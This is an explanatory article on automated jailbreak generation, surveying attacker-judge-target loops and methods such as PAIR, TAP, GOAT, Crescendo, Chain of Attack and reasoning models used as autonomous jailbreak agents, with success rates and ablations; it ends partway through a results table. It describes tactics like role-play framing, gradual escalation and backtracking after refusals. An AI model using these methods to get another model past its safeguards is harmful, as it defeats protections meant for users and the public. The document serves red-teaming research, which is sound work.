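# Chain-of-thought and self-reflection in automated jailbreak generation

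## How one model attacks another and learns from the reply

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon or a fraud. A *jailbreak* is a prompt or dialogue that gets a model to produce what this training should make it refuse. In automated jailbreak generation, another language model writes an attempt, reads the reply, works out what went wrong and tries again. Researchers have increasingly used this method since 2022 because writing jailbreaks by hand takes skill and time.

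*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement. The *attacker* is a model that writes adversarial prompts, and the *target* is the model or agent whose safeguards are being tested. The *judge*, which can be another model or a plain program, decides whether an attempt worked. Some judges also give a score or an explanation. The *query budget* limits how many messages the attacker may send to the target. Chao and colleagues ran 30 separate streams of at most three rounds each, so their attacker had up to 90 queries for each harmful request. It only needed to send text to the target and read the replies.

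Developers attack their own models to find weaknesses before someone else does, a practice known as red teaming. People can write the attacks by hand, but this is slow and exposes them to a lot of toxic text. The case for automation is stronger with *agents*, models that call tools, read files and act for a user. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, argue that hand-made attacks cannot cover the breadth of what agents do. Agents can also be attacked in two ways. In direct misuse, the user gives the harmful instruction. In *prompt injection*, someone plants the instruction in material that the agent reads during an innocent task, such as a web page or a file. The same loop works for both, except that the attacker's text goes in a different place.

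The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts or goals that a judge counts as successes, so the judge's mistakes affect it. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 100 pairs of prompts and replies, about half of them jailbreaks, and compared six automatic judges with the majority vote. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 88% of the time but counted 16% of the harmless pairs as jailbreaks. Preferring to undercount, they chose Llama Guard, an open-source classifier that had a false-positive rate of only 7% but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. A laxer judge would have given the same attack a higher success rate. The rate also depends on how many tries the attack gets. If each try has an independent 5% chance of working, an attack with twenty tries will succeed at least once 64% of the time.

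### Reasoning, reflection and memory

An attacker can reason before it writes a prompt, analyse a prompt that failed, and keep those analyses for later rounds. These three abilities are easy to confuse. Researchers first tried each one on ordinary tasks.

A *chain of thought* is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked problems in the prompt, steps included, and the model wrote similar steps for a new problem. This more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. It did not help small models, which wrote fluent steps that made no sense. Wei and colleagues also tried having the model write a row of dots in place of the reasoning, and having it reason after the answer. Neither did better than no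 reasoning at all, so the steps need content and must come before the answer. Chao and colleagues cite this result to support having their attacker write a short assessment of what to improve alongside each new prompt.

The 2022 comparison is harder to make today, because models now reason when nobody asks them to. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) strictly told 29 open-weight models to give only the final answer, without showing any working. A third of the answers were long anyway, and long answers often contained reasoning. For Qwen4-Max, the most accurate of the 36 models in the study, chain-of-thought prompting added 2.7 points on competition maths compared with just asking for a direct answer. It added 16.0 points compared with starting the answer for the model and cutting it off a few words later. The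 flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off. When an experiment compares an attacker "with reasoning" to one "without", it is therefore worth checking how the experimenters stopped the second one from reasoning.

*Reflection* is a model's written analysis of an earlier attempt and its result, which then shapes the next attempt. In *Self-Refine* (2023), Madaan, Tandon and colleagues had a single model write a draft, criticise it and revise it, for up to four rounds. The average gain over seven tasks was about 20 points. Most of it came from tasks where quality is partly a matter of taste. For example, raters preferred GPT-4's revised dialogue replies 74.6% of the time, against 25.4% for its first drafts. In maths, GPT-4 improved only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The problem was poor criticism, as 94% of ChatGPT's feedback on its own maths solutions was that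 everything looked good. Specific criticism also helped more than generic criticism. When rewriting a text to reverse its sentiment, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a memory. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third component turns the score and the record of the attempt into a short written lesson. The actor reads the last one to three lessons before it tries again. In AlfWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, one agent failed to examine a mug under a lamp. Its stored lesson was to go to the desk with the lamp first and then look for the mug, and the next run succeeded. Over repeated trials the method solved 130 of 134 tasks, while the same agent without reflection stopped improving after six or seven trials. On questions about Wikipedia articles,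 an agent with written reflections scored 8 points higher than one that could only reread its last attempt, so the reflections helped beyond keeping the old attempt available.

Shinn and colleagues also tested the parts of their method separately, on 50 hard programming problems in Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. It solved 52% with reflection but no tests to run, 60% with tests but no reflection, and 68% with both. A difference of eight points is only four problems, so the evidence is weak, but the results suggest that tests and reflection help only in combination. The method failed on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the reflections were unhelpful and the researchers stopped after four trials. They concluded that it does not suit tasks that require a lot of exploration. The same weakness could affect jailbreaking, where an attacker may need a new idea more than a better version of the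 old one.

*Reasoning models*, which developers train to reason at length before they answer, often recheck an answer they already have in their chains of thought, and researchers call this reflection too. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined eight such models on maths problems. More than 90% of the rechecks confirmed the existing answer, and for most models under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. But an attacker that has just read a refusal has new evidence, which a model rechecking its own draft lacks.

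### Why feedback from outside matters

The strongest evidence on this point comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which found that models became less accurate when they reviewed and corrected their own answers without outside help. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on GSM8K after two rounds, and GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 41.8% on a test of common sense. Earlier studies, including Reflexion, had reported gains, but Huang and colleagues traced these to using the correct answers to decide when the model should stop. With that help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K. They also found that part of Self-Refine's success came from a poor first prompt. When the prompt for one writing task stated the requirements properly, first drafts scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

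The objection about correct answers mostly does not apply to an attacker. Someone who already has the answer key does not need a model to solve a maths problem. In red teaming, though, the attacker can read the target's reply, and a judge can check it using only information that a real adversary would have. This is closer to the setting in *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), where models corrected themselves more reliably with external tools than by self-checking alone.

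It is less clear how much the attacker gains from the content of the feedback, beyond a bare yes or no. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) gave GPT-4 graph-colouring puzzles. It solved 16% on the first attempt and 2% when it criticised its own answers. It solved 37% when a reliable program pointed out the first error each time, but 40% when the researchers repeated the same question up to 15 times and let the program pick out a correct answer. On this evidence, the program's criticism added nothing. Stechly and colleagues lean towards this reading, but their results on Blocksworld, a block-stacking problem, go against it. There, GPT-4 solved 87% with first-error feedback and 68% with 15 plain repeats. Researchers have since studied the same question in attackers.

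Newer models are much better at using feedback than at producing it. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) graded 34 models against checklists over five turns. Without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 29.5% to 31.3%. Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4% when it was told at each turn which items it had missed. Showing Gemini 2.5 Pro the checklist raised its score to 75.8%, so a good part of its difficulty was in finding errors rather than fixing them.

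By 2026 the best models could almost always fix a draft when told exactly what was wrong with it. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with checkable constraints, such as an exact word count, and had a program report every remaining violation. Within eight revisions, GPT-5.6 Sol met the constraints in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, while the weakest model met them in 17.4%. Model size did not reliably predict success, as Llama 3.1 8B (75.8%) beat Qwen3 32B (56.0%). In failed runs, models often repeated an earlier draft word for word.

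A refusal is much less informative than a list of violations. It shows that the prompt failed, but often not which feature of the prompt caused the failure, so the attacker has to infer the cause. This inference is the *diagnosis*, and turning it into the next attempt is the *proposal*.

### The loop in symbols

Fix a goal $g$, and let $x_k$ be the attacker's $k$-th prompt. The target $T$ returns a reply and the judge $J$ gives a verdict, 1 for success and 0 for failure:

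$$r_k = T(x_k), \qquad y_k = J(x_k, r_k).$$

If $y_k = 0$ and some budget remains, the attacker writes a diagnosis and then a new prompt:

$$c_k = C(x_k, r_k, y_k), \qquad x_{k+1} = P(x_k, c_k, h_k).$$

Here $h_k$ is the history of earlier prompts, replies, verdicts and diagnoses. The judge, the diagnosis and the proposal also depend on $g$, though the formulas omit it. Kang, Rawls and colleagues write nearly the same equations for agents. Their $r_k$ is a whole trajectory, including the agent's tool calls, the tools' outputs and the final state of the environment.

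In these formulas, Self-Refine's criticism corresponds to $C$ and Reflexion's memory to $h_k$. Chain of thought is a way of computing $C$ or $P$ in which the model writes out its reasoning before it produces an output.

*Resampling* means trying again without using anything learned from earlier failures. The proposal shrinks to

$$x_{k+1} = P(g),$$

drawn afresh each time. The last prompt, the diagnosis and the history all vanish, and the verdict $y_k$ serves only to end the search. An attacker that rereads its failed prompts but writes no diagnosis falls in between: it loses $c_k$ and keeps the rest.

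A *static attack* applies a fixed transformation or template $S$ to every goal $g$, so the prompt is $x = S(g)$. The prompt doesn't depend on the round number $k$, because the target's replies can't change it. Sending the same prompt again helps only if the target's answers vary by chance.

Real systems mix independent attempts with revisions based on feedback. In Chao and colleagues' set-up, the 30 streams start independently, so up to 30 of the 90 queries are first attempts that use no feedback, and at most 60 are revisions. A success rate for the whole budget does not show whether first attempts or revisions produced the successes.

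### What the target remembers

The formula $r_k = T(x_k)$ assumes that the target sees only the current prompt. In this method, called *single-prompt refinement*, the attacker still keeps its full history. Chao and colleagues use this method, and Kang, Rawls and colleagues likewise reset the agent's environment before every attempt.

In a *multi-turn attack* the attempts are messages in one dialogue, and the target remembers all of it:

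$$r_k = T(x_1, r_1, \ldots, x_{k-1}, r_{k-1}, x_k).$$

This can help either side. The attacker can build up to a request gradually, through messages that each look innocent. But a clumsy early message and the target's refusal of it also stay in the conversation, and may make the target more likely to refuse later requests.

Single-prompt refinement also yields one prompt that a tester can reuse on another model, whereas the last message of a successful multi-turn attack may not work by itself. The two methods' success rates are not comparable even when both use the same number of queries, because twenty queries start twenty separate conversations in single-prompt refinement but can all go to one conversation in a multi-turn attack.

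### Three rounds with a harmless secret

Suppose a developer instructs a target model never to reveal the word "heron". The judge is a program that searches each reply for that word. The attacker has only the information that a secret word exists, and the target processes each prompt without access to earlier ones.

In the first round, the attacker's prompt requests the word directly. The target refuses and mentions that it has instructions to keep a word private. The judge finds no "heron" in the reply, so $y_1 = 0$. The attacker attributes the failure to requesting exactly what the instruction protects, and revises the prompt to request what the word refers to instead of the word itself.

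The second reply describes a tall grey bird that stands in shallow water and catches fish. Any human reader would recognize that this reveals the secret, but the judge again returns 0, a false negative, because success is defined as the appearance of an exact string. The attacker's diagnosis that the target withholds the word but not its meaning is more useful than the score. The reply also reveals the subject, so the attacker's next prompt asks for a short paragraph about wading birds and does not mention a secret.

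In the third round, the target writes the paragraph with "heron" in it, so the judge returns 1 and the loop stops after three queries. The developer should distrust this verdict, because a paragraph about wading birds would probably contain the word even if the target had no secret. Sending the same prompt to a copy of the target without the instruction would show whether the word appears anyway.

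An attacker that only resampled would have kept generating new requests for the word, and would not have used the description even if the target had given one. In a multi-turn version, the target would have seen its earlier refusal and its description of the bird when it received the third request, and might have avoided the word. The second diagnosis is the most valuable result for the developer because it shows that the instruction has to cover the word's meaning as well as its spelling.

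## Attackers told to explain each failure before trying again (2022–2024)

Early automated red teaming used the target's replies mainly as a source of scores. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) had Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model, write questions for a chatbot that ran on the same model. A smaller classifier estimated how likely each reply was to be offensive. Any offensive reply counted, so the attacker could succeed by asking very many questions without pursuing a particular harmful request. With no examples or feedback, it wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them, about 18,000, drew an offensive reply. Few of these would count as jailbreaks, because the chatbot's guidance on how to behave came from a hand-written prompt and only 2.3% of the questions were themselves offensive.

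Perez and colleagues then used the scores to make the attacker better. In one method they put five earlier questions into its prompt as examples, choosing question $x_i$ with probability

$$\Pr(x_i) \propto e^{p_i/0.1},$$

where $p_i$ is the classifier's probability that the reply to $x_i$ was offensive. A question with $p_i = 0.9$ was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to appear as one with $p_i = 0.1$. They also fine-tuned the attacker on the questions that had worked. Finally they trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward that rose with $p_i$. This pushed the rate of offensive replies above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible". The attacker had hit on one productive question, about what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, and kept asking versions of it. A stronger penalty for drifting away from the original model preserved more variety and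 gave a lower success rate.

In all these methods, the attacker received either a number or a list of questions that had worked, but never the text of a reply, so it could not diagnose why an attempt had failed.

The attacker did read replies in one other experiment, where the two models talked for up to eight turns each. It saw the dialogue so far and continued it, but nobody asked it to analyse what had gone wrong. The share of offensive replies rose as the conversations went on. Adaptation by the attacker may have had little to do with this rise, because the target also read the dialogue, and its offensive replies tended to follow earlier ones.

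### PAIR: a written note with every prompt

Chao and colleagues called their 2023 method PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement. A PAIR attacker pursues one specific harmful request and reads every reply in full. A single stream runs as follows:

1. The attacker starts with the harmful request, general instructions, and a few examples of attacks with explanations of why they might work. It writes a first prompt.
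2. The target answers that prompt without access to any earlier round.
3. The judge reads the prompt and the reply and returns a verdict.
4. After a failure, the program adds the prompt, the reply and the verdict to the attacker's conversation. The attacker reads the whole conversation and writes the next prompt.

Each time, the attacker has to fill in two fields. The "improvement" field holds a few sentences on how to interpret the target's reply and how the prompt should change. The "prompt" field holds the new attempt. In symbols, one call to the attacker $A$ produces both the diagnosis and the proposal:

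$$(c_k, x_{k+1}) = A(g, h_k, x_k, r_k, y_k).$$

The attacker writes the note $c_k$ before the new prompt, so the prompt can draw on it. In the example with the secret word "heron", the attacker's second diagnosis would have gone in the "improvement" field. The first note in a stream has no failure to explain, so with three rounds per stream, at most two notes respond to a refusal.

The streams run in parallel and share no information. Chao and colleagues wrote three versions of the attacker's instructions, built around role-play, logical appeal and appeals to authority, and spread them over the 30 streams. They chose many short streams over a few long ones after testing streams of up to twelve rounds. Most successes came from the first or second query, and further rounds added less and less. This weakens the case for refinement, the method's main selling point, because a success on the first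 query involves no feedback. In streams of more than 50 rounds, performance dropped because the attacker got stuck in a loop.

With Mixtral, an open-weight model, as the attacker and Llama Guard as the judge, PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 harmful requests against Vicuna, an open model with little safety training. It succeeded on 73% against Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4, all within 90 queries per request. It mostly failed against Llama 2 (4%), Claude Instant 1.2 (3%) and Claude 2.1 (0%). Newer models have since replaced all of these targets, and those of the other attacks from this period, so the success rates do not show what PAIR can do against the models of 2026.

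PAIR needed strikingly few queries for its time. Successful runs took 10 queries on average against Vicuna and about 24 against GPT-4, although these averages leave out the runs that failed. The main automated alternative was GCG, which uses the target's internal gradients to search for a string of characters that breaks its safeguards. GCG used about 256,000 queries per request and succeeded on 56% of requests against Vicuna. Chao and colleagues also tried ten popular static, hand-written templates, which averaged a 56% success rate against Vicuna but only 3% against GPT-4. PAIR's 48% against GPT-4 comes from up to 90 tries per request, whereas the 3% is an average over single templates, so the difference may not be due to feedback alone.

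PAIR's prompts also worked on models the attacker had never queried. Of the prompts that succeeded against GPT-4, 65% also succeeded against GPT-3.5 and 44% against Gemini Pro, but 2% or fewer against the Claude models. Chao and colleagues also reused prompts to test defences, collecting them from an undefended target and sending them to a defended one. SmoothLLM, a defence that makes small random changes to the prompt, cut the success rate against GPT-4 from 48% to 25%. The attacker never read a reply from the defended system, so this experiment does not show how well SmoothLLM resists an attacker that can learn from its replies.

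### How much the note contributes

In one experiment, Chao and colleagues tested the effect of the written note by removing the instructions for the "improvement" field and leaving the rest of PAIR unchanged. With Mixtral attacking Vicuna, the success rate fell from 93% to 87%, and the average number of queries per success rose from 13.0 to 14.7. They concluded that chain of thought helps the attacker's search.

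The evidence for this is thin. The default set-up, apparently unchanged, scored 88% in another of their experiments, so two runs of the full method differ by almost as much as the runs with and without the note. If the test used the same 100 requests, the difference is six requests, which could easily be chance. The target was also the weakest of the seven. An attacker that succeeds nine times in ten has little room to improve, so a note might matter more against a model that refuses more often.

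The experiment also measures only the value of writing an explanation, not the value of reading the replies. The attacker without the note could still see every failed prompt and reply, and could react to them. Measuring the value of reading the replies would have required an attacker with no access to replies or history. Mixtral was not a reasoning model, though, so the attacker without a note was probably not reasoning at length elsewhere. Experimenters can no longer assume this, because an attacker may now be a reasoning model.

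Other parts of PAIR made a larger difference. Removing the example attacks lowered the success rate from 93% to 76%. Replacing Mixtral with GPT-3.5 as the attacker lowered it from 88% to 69%, which Chao and colleagues attribute partly to GPT-3.5's own safety training and partly to formatting problems. Among the tactics, the role-play instructions accounted for 82 of the 88 successes against Vicuna. Much of PAIR's strength may therefore have come from the instructions people wrote before the first query.

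### TAP: several explanations of the same failure

A PAIR stream commits to one explanation per failure. If the explanation is wrong, the next prompt inherits the mistake. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, changed this with a method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning, or TAP. It uses PAIR's instructions for the attacker, including the "improvement" field, but organises the search as a tree:

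1. From each surviving prompt, the attacker writes four revisions, each with its own note.
2. The judge discards revisions that no longer ask for the information in the original request.
3. The target answers the rest, each in a fresh conversation, and the judge scores the replies from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search.
4. If none succeeds, the ten highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round, for up to ten rounds.

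*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes TAP as a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best candidates at each level. Without branching or pruning, TAP reduces to a single PAIR stream. TAP makes at most $10 \times 4 \times 10 = 400$ queries per request, but most runs ended much earlier.

Mehrotra and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 harmful requests, with Vicuna as the attacker and GPT-4 as the judge. They also labelled the replies themselves, without knowing which method had produced them. The table gives the success rates by both measures. The mean number of queries includes failed runs.

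| Target | PAIR, GPT-4 judge | TAP, GPT-4 judge | PAIR, human labels | TAP, human labels | PAIR, mean queries | TAP, mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 76% | 68% | 80% | 37.7 | 23.1 |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 90% | 60% | 74% | 39.6 | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 84% | 58% | 76% | 47.1 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 94% | 62% | 88% | 40.3 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 60% | 22% | 42% | 55.0 | 116.2 |
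| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 4% | 0% | 4% | 60.0 | 66.4 |

TAP did better than PAIR by both measures on every target in the table. Its lead is smaller by the human labels than by GPT-4's scores against four of the six targets. The largest change is against GPT-4 Turbo, where the lead shrinks from 40 points to 18, but against GPT-4o it grows from 16 to 26. One possible reason for the smaller leads is that GPT-4 both guided the search and scored the outcome, so a prompt it wrongly scored as a jailbreak ended the run as a success. Mehrotra and colleagues estimate that this judge had a false-positive rate of 13% and missed no real jailbreaks. That is hard to reconcile with PAIR's results against GPT-4 Turbo, where human labelers counted more successes than the judge did. The two measures probably use somewhat different definitions of a jailbreak.

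The ablations, all against GPT-4 Turbo, suggest that branching contributed most to the method's success. When the attacker wrote one revision per prompt instead of four, the success rate fell from 84% to 48%. It fell even though Mehrotra and colleagues repeated the unbranched version 40 times per request and counted any success, which took more queries on average (33.1) than the full method (22.5). The attacker wrote a note before every prompt in both versions, but it succeeded far more often when it wrote four notes and four prompts per failure than when it wrote one of each.

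There are at least two explanations for this. The attacker's first diagnosis may often be poor, so a few alternatives raise the chance that one is right. Or the diagnoses may hardly matter, and branching may help because it produces more varied prompts. Mehrotra and colleagues favour variety as the explanation. They noticed that many of PAIR's streams began with nearly identical strategies, probably because every stream starts from the same empty history. Branches quickly acquire different histories, so the attacker's prompts diverge. No ablation tests whether the notes contribute to this divergence.

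Pruning mainly saved queries. When the judge stopped discarding off-topic prompts, the average rose from 22.5 to 55.4 queries and the success rate fell to 72%. The success rate fell even though the method tried more prompts, because off-topic ones could take up the ten places in the next round and push out better ones.

The same work found that when an attacker could see that its off-topic prompt had failed, its next prompt was more likely to be off-topic as well, with a probability of up to 50%. Old failures in the history can serve as examples to imitate, even when the instructions tell the attacker to learn from them.

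Two smaller experiments bear on what information the attacker needs about a failure. In the first, the judge returned only success or failure instead of a score from 1 to 10. TAP then succeeded on 86% of requests, compared with 84% before, a difference of one request out of 50. With binary scores, all failed prompts tie, so the choice of which ten to keep becomes arbitrary. The finer score apparently helped neither the selection nor the attacker, which could still read the reply and estimate how close it had come.

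In the other experiment, Mehrotra and colleagues gave the attacker simpler instructions, and the success rate was 82%. They present this as a test of removing the detailed examples, but the simpler instructions also omit the "improvement" field and ask only for a new prompt. Without the examples or the written note, TAP succeeded on just one fewer request, but it needed an average of 35.0 queries instead of 22.5. Because the experiment removed both at once, it cannot show whether the notes or the examples may have made the search more efficient.

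The quality of the judge mattered more than any of this. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, TAP's success rate, as measured by GPT-4, fell from 84% to 4%. The weaker judge wrongly classified responses as jailbreaks, so the search stopped after four or five queries. With Llama Guard, which could not check whether prompts were on topic, the success rate was 26%.

Mehrotra and colleagues also attacked targets behind a filter that used Llama Guard to replace unsafe replies with a refusal. Here the attacker did read the defended system's replies. TAP still succeeded on 80% of requests against GPT-4 Turbo, using 33.9 queries on average, while PAIR's success rate fell from 44% to 22%.

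### GOAT: observation, thought and strategy in a conversation

PAIR and TAP both look for a single prompt, whereas ordinary users try something else in the same conversation after a refusal. In *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2024) at Meta built an attacker called the Generative Offensive Agent Tester (GOAT) to imitate this behavior.

At every turn, the GOAT attacker writes an observation about the target's last reply, a thought about how far the conversation has moved towards the goal, a strategy giving the next tactic and the reason for it, and finally its message to the target. The observation and thought make up the diagnosis, and the strategy begins the proposal. The target sees only the messages, while the attacker keeps its reasoning in its history and can return to it later. In one published excerpt, the attacker observed that the target had complied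 but with visible reservations. It then chose a different fictional setting in which those reservations would seem out of place.

Its instructions describe seven tactics, in three groups: steering the wording of the reply, surrounding the harmful request with harmless ones, and fictional settings. The attacker can combine them freely. The underlying model was "helpful-only", meaning it was trained to comply with requests whether or not they were safe, and it had no special training in red teaming. Pavlova and colleagues note that the attacker needed to reason well to handle the long instructions, and that it sometimes responded to its own strategy instead of carrying it out. The reasoning models of 2025 needed much less instruction.

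GOAT succeeded on 97% of 100 harmful requests against Llama 3.1 8B, 88% against GPT-4 Turbo and 85% against Llama 2 7B. It had ten conversations of up to five turns for each request, or up to 50 messages, and a single unsafe reply in any of them counted as success. This measure is generous, since an independent 19% chance of success per conversation would produce the 88% result.

Success also rose with the number of turns. Pavlova and colleagues suggest that the attacker was reinforcing or changing its strategy, and that targets may be less safe in longer conversations. But longer conversations also contain more replies, and each reply is another chance for a real success or a mistake by the judge. The attacker's choice of tactics gives some support to the idea that it adapted. In successful conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, it nearly always opened with a hypothetical setting, but by the final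 turn it used its tactics much more evenly.

GOAT's attacker assesses the replies itself during the conversation, through its written observations and thoughts, and a separate judge scores them only at the end. This cut the number of model calls per turn to a third of that needed by Crescendo, the multi-turn attack used as the baseline. Because GOAT uses the written reasoning both to explain failures and to track progress, any test that removed the reasoning would remove both functions.

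### Crescendo: escalation from the target's own words

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes Crescendo, an attack developed at Microsoft. It opens with an innocent question related to the goal, then moves closer in small steps, with each message building on the target model's last reply. The paper compares this to the foot-in-the-door effect in psychology, where people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. The attack is hard for an input filter to catch because no single message looks harmful.

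Crescendo depends on the target's replies, but mostly as material for its next message, whereas a PAIR attacker reads them to find out why an attempt failed. Crescendo handles refusals by *backtracking*, which means deleting the refused message from the conversation, rewriting it and sending it again. The conversation then contains no record of the refusal, which removes one disadvantage of multi-turn attacks.

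Russinovich and colleagues first ran the attack by hand on ten tasks and seven chat systems, with at most four attempts at each combination, and succeeded in 69 of the 70. This shows that the safeguards of early 2024 were weak against patient people, but it is not comparable to the success rate of an automated attack because skilled humans wrote the messages and diagnosed failures themselves.

A tool called Crescendomation automates the attack. A model writes the messages, using feedback on the quality of the target's output and on whether the target refused. On a set of standard harmful requests, the tool outperformed earlier attacks, including PAIR, by 29–61% on GPT-4 and by 49–71% on Gemini Pro. GPT-4 also judged whether the attacks succeeded, but it sometimes acknowledged that the target had completed the task and still declined to mark it a success because doing so would violate its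 safety rules. A second GPT-4 judge, which reviewed the first one's verdict and reasoning, caught many of these cases.

Crescendo differs from PAIR in that it uses a conversation, escalates gradually, backtracks, and gives its attacker a different kind of feedback. Any of these differences could explain its advantage over PAIR, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of written reasoning.

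The comparison between GOAT and Crescendo comes a little closer to testing the effect of reasoning. Pavlova and colleagues rebuilt Crescendo with the same helpful-only model as the attacker and gave both methods five requests to the target per conversation. GOAT did better on every target, whether the methods had one conversation or ten. But GOAT also had seven tactics to choose from, while Crescendo follows one. The five-request limit also hurts Crescendo because it escalates slowly, and they found that it took more turns to reach its peak. They report that adding their reasoning technique to Crescendo improved it as well. That is a better test of reasoning than the main comparison because the escalation strategy stays the same.

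*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) later ran automated Crescendo with higher limits of ten turns and ten backtracks. The target used *circuit breakers*, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. A scoring model counted 54.2% of the attacks as successful. Earlier work had found that the same defence cut the success rate of unfamiliar single-prompt attacks to an average of 3.8%. However, the scoring model did not always apply the researchers' definition of success, so they carried out five attacks by hand to have examples they could trust.

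### Chain of Attack: a fixed plan with and without feedback

Among the multi-turn attacks, *Chain of Attack* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tests feedback most directly. It starts by having a model plan a whole conversation of up to five messages that move gradually towards the goal. The sample plan contains "improvement" notes like PAIR's, but the model wrote them before the target had replied, so they are planning rather than diagnosis.

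During the attack, a second component measures progress by how close each reply is in meaning to the harmful request. Let $S_t$ be the closeness of the reply at turn $t$, and let $S'_t$ be the closeness of the reply when the target receives the same message alone, with no conversation before it. The method then chooses between three moves:

$$
\begin{aligned}
S_t > S_{t-1} \text{ and } S_t > S'_t &: \text{ go on to the next turn},\\
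S_t < S_{t-1} \text{ and } S'_t > S_{t-1} &: \text{ go back one turn},\\
\text{otherwise} &: \text{ rewrite the current message}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The method goes back when the current message would have done better on its own, a sign that the earlier conversation is getting in the way. This crude arithmetic diagnosis locates the problem in either the current message or the conversation before it, but doesn't identify what the problem is.

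To write a new message, the attacker receives the goal, the turn number, the previous message, the target's reply and a score for that reply. This is less than a PAIR attacker gets, because it covers only the latest exchange.

Yang and colleagues compared the full method with a version that only sent the planned messages in order. On the 50 requests that PAIR's developers compiled, feedback raised the success rate from 28% to 68% against GPT-3.5, from 42% to 96% against Vicuna and from 4% to 28% against Llama 2. PAIR scored 60%, 100% and 10% in the same experiment.

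These gains are several times larger than the six points that PAIR's written note added, but they reflect several changes made at once. The fixed version had no feedback. The full version added the rule for choosing moves and an attacker that read the last reply and its score. It could also run for up to 20 iterations, whereas a fixed plan ends after at most five turns, so some of the improvement must come from having more tries.

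The choice of judge is another reason for caution. Yang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to decide whether an attack had succeeded, the same model that produced so many false positives as TAP's judge. The instructions were different, so the error rate may have been too. But a lenient judge inflates the success rate most for the method that submits more replies, which here was the version with feedback. Measuring how much the attacker gained from reading the replies would require giving both versions the same number of tries and the same rule for choosing moves, and hiding the replies from one of the attackers.

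## Reasoning models as attackers (2025)

The attacks of 2023 and 2024 needed a lot of written guidance. A reasoning model plans without such prompting, in a chain of thought hidden from the target, so it might need far less help to attack. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) tested this with four reasoning models and nine targets, and reported a headline success rate of 97.14%. The study appeared as a preprint in August 2025 and in *Nature Communications* in February 2026.

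The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. In each conversation, the attacker's instructions contained one of 70 harmful requests, along with advice on pacing the attack, handling refusals and persuading the target. The requests covered seven areas, including cybercrime, weapons and drugs. The target's only instruction was to be a helpful assistant, and the researchers never showed it the request itself. After a neutral greeting, the two models talked for ten turns without supervision. The researchers ran every attacker against every target on every request, which produced 2,520 conversations and 25,200 replies.

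Three judges (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3) scored every reply from 0 to 5. A 5 meant guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow, and only a 5 counted as a jailbreak. This is stricter than GOAT's measure, which counted any unsafe reply. On a sample of 100 replies, the judges' average scores closely matched those of the three researchers. But the judges agreed only moderately with one another about exact scores (a Cohen's kappa of 0.516, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the main result depends on whether a reply scores exactly 5. The researchers also could not check whether all the harmful guidance would work.

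### What the 97.14% counts

The figure means that 68 of the 70 requests drew a top-scoring reply from at least one target, under at least one attacker, at some point in the ten turns. Each request was tried in 36 conversations. If every conversation had an independent 10% chance of success, about 98% of requests would succeed at least once. Real conversations are not independent, because some targets are much weaker than others, but the example shows that the headline figure can be far higher than the chance that a given attacker beats a given target.

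The results for each attacker are more informative. In the table, a request counts as a success for an attacker if any of the nine targets gave a top-scoring reply.

| Attacker | Successful requests, of 70 | Success rate | Mean harm score, all turns | Refusals, of 6,300 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 90% | 1.845 | 1,236 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 61 | 87.14% | 2.192 | 1,014 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 71.43% | 1.704 | 801 |
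| Qwen3 235B | 9 | 12.86% | 0.55 | 2,003 |

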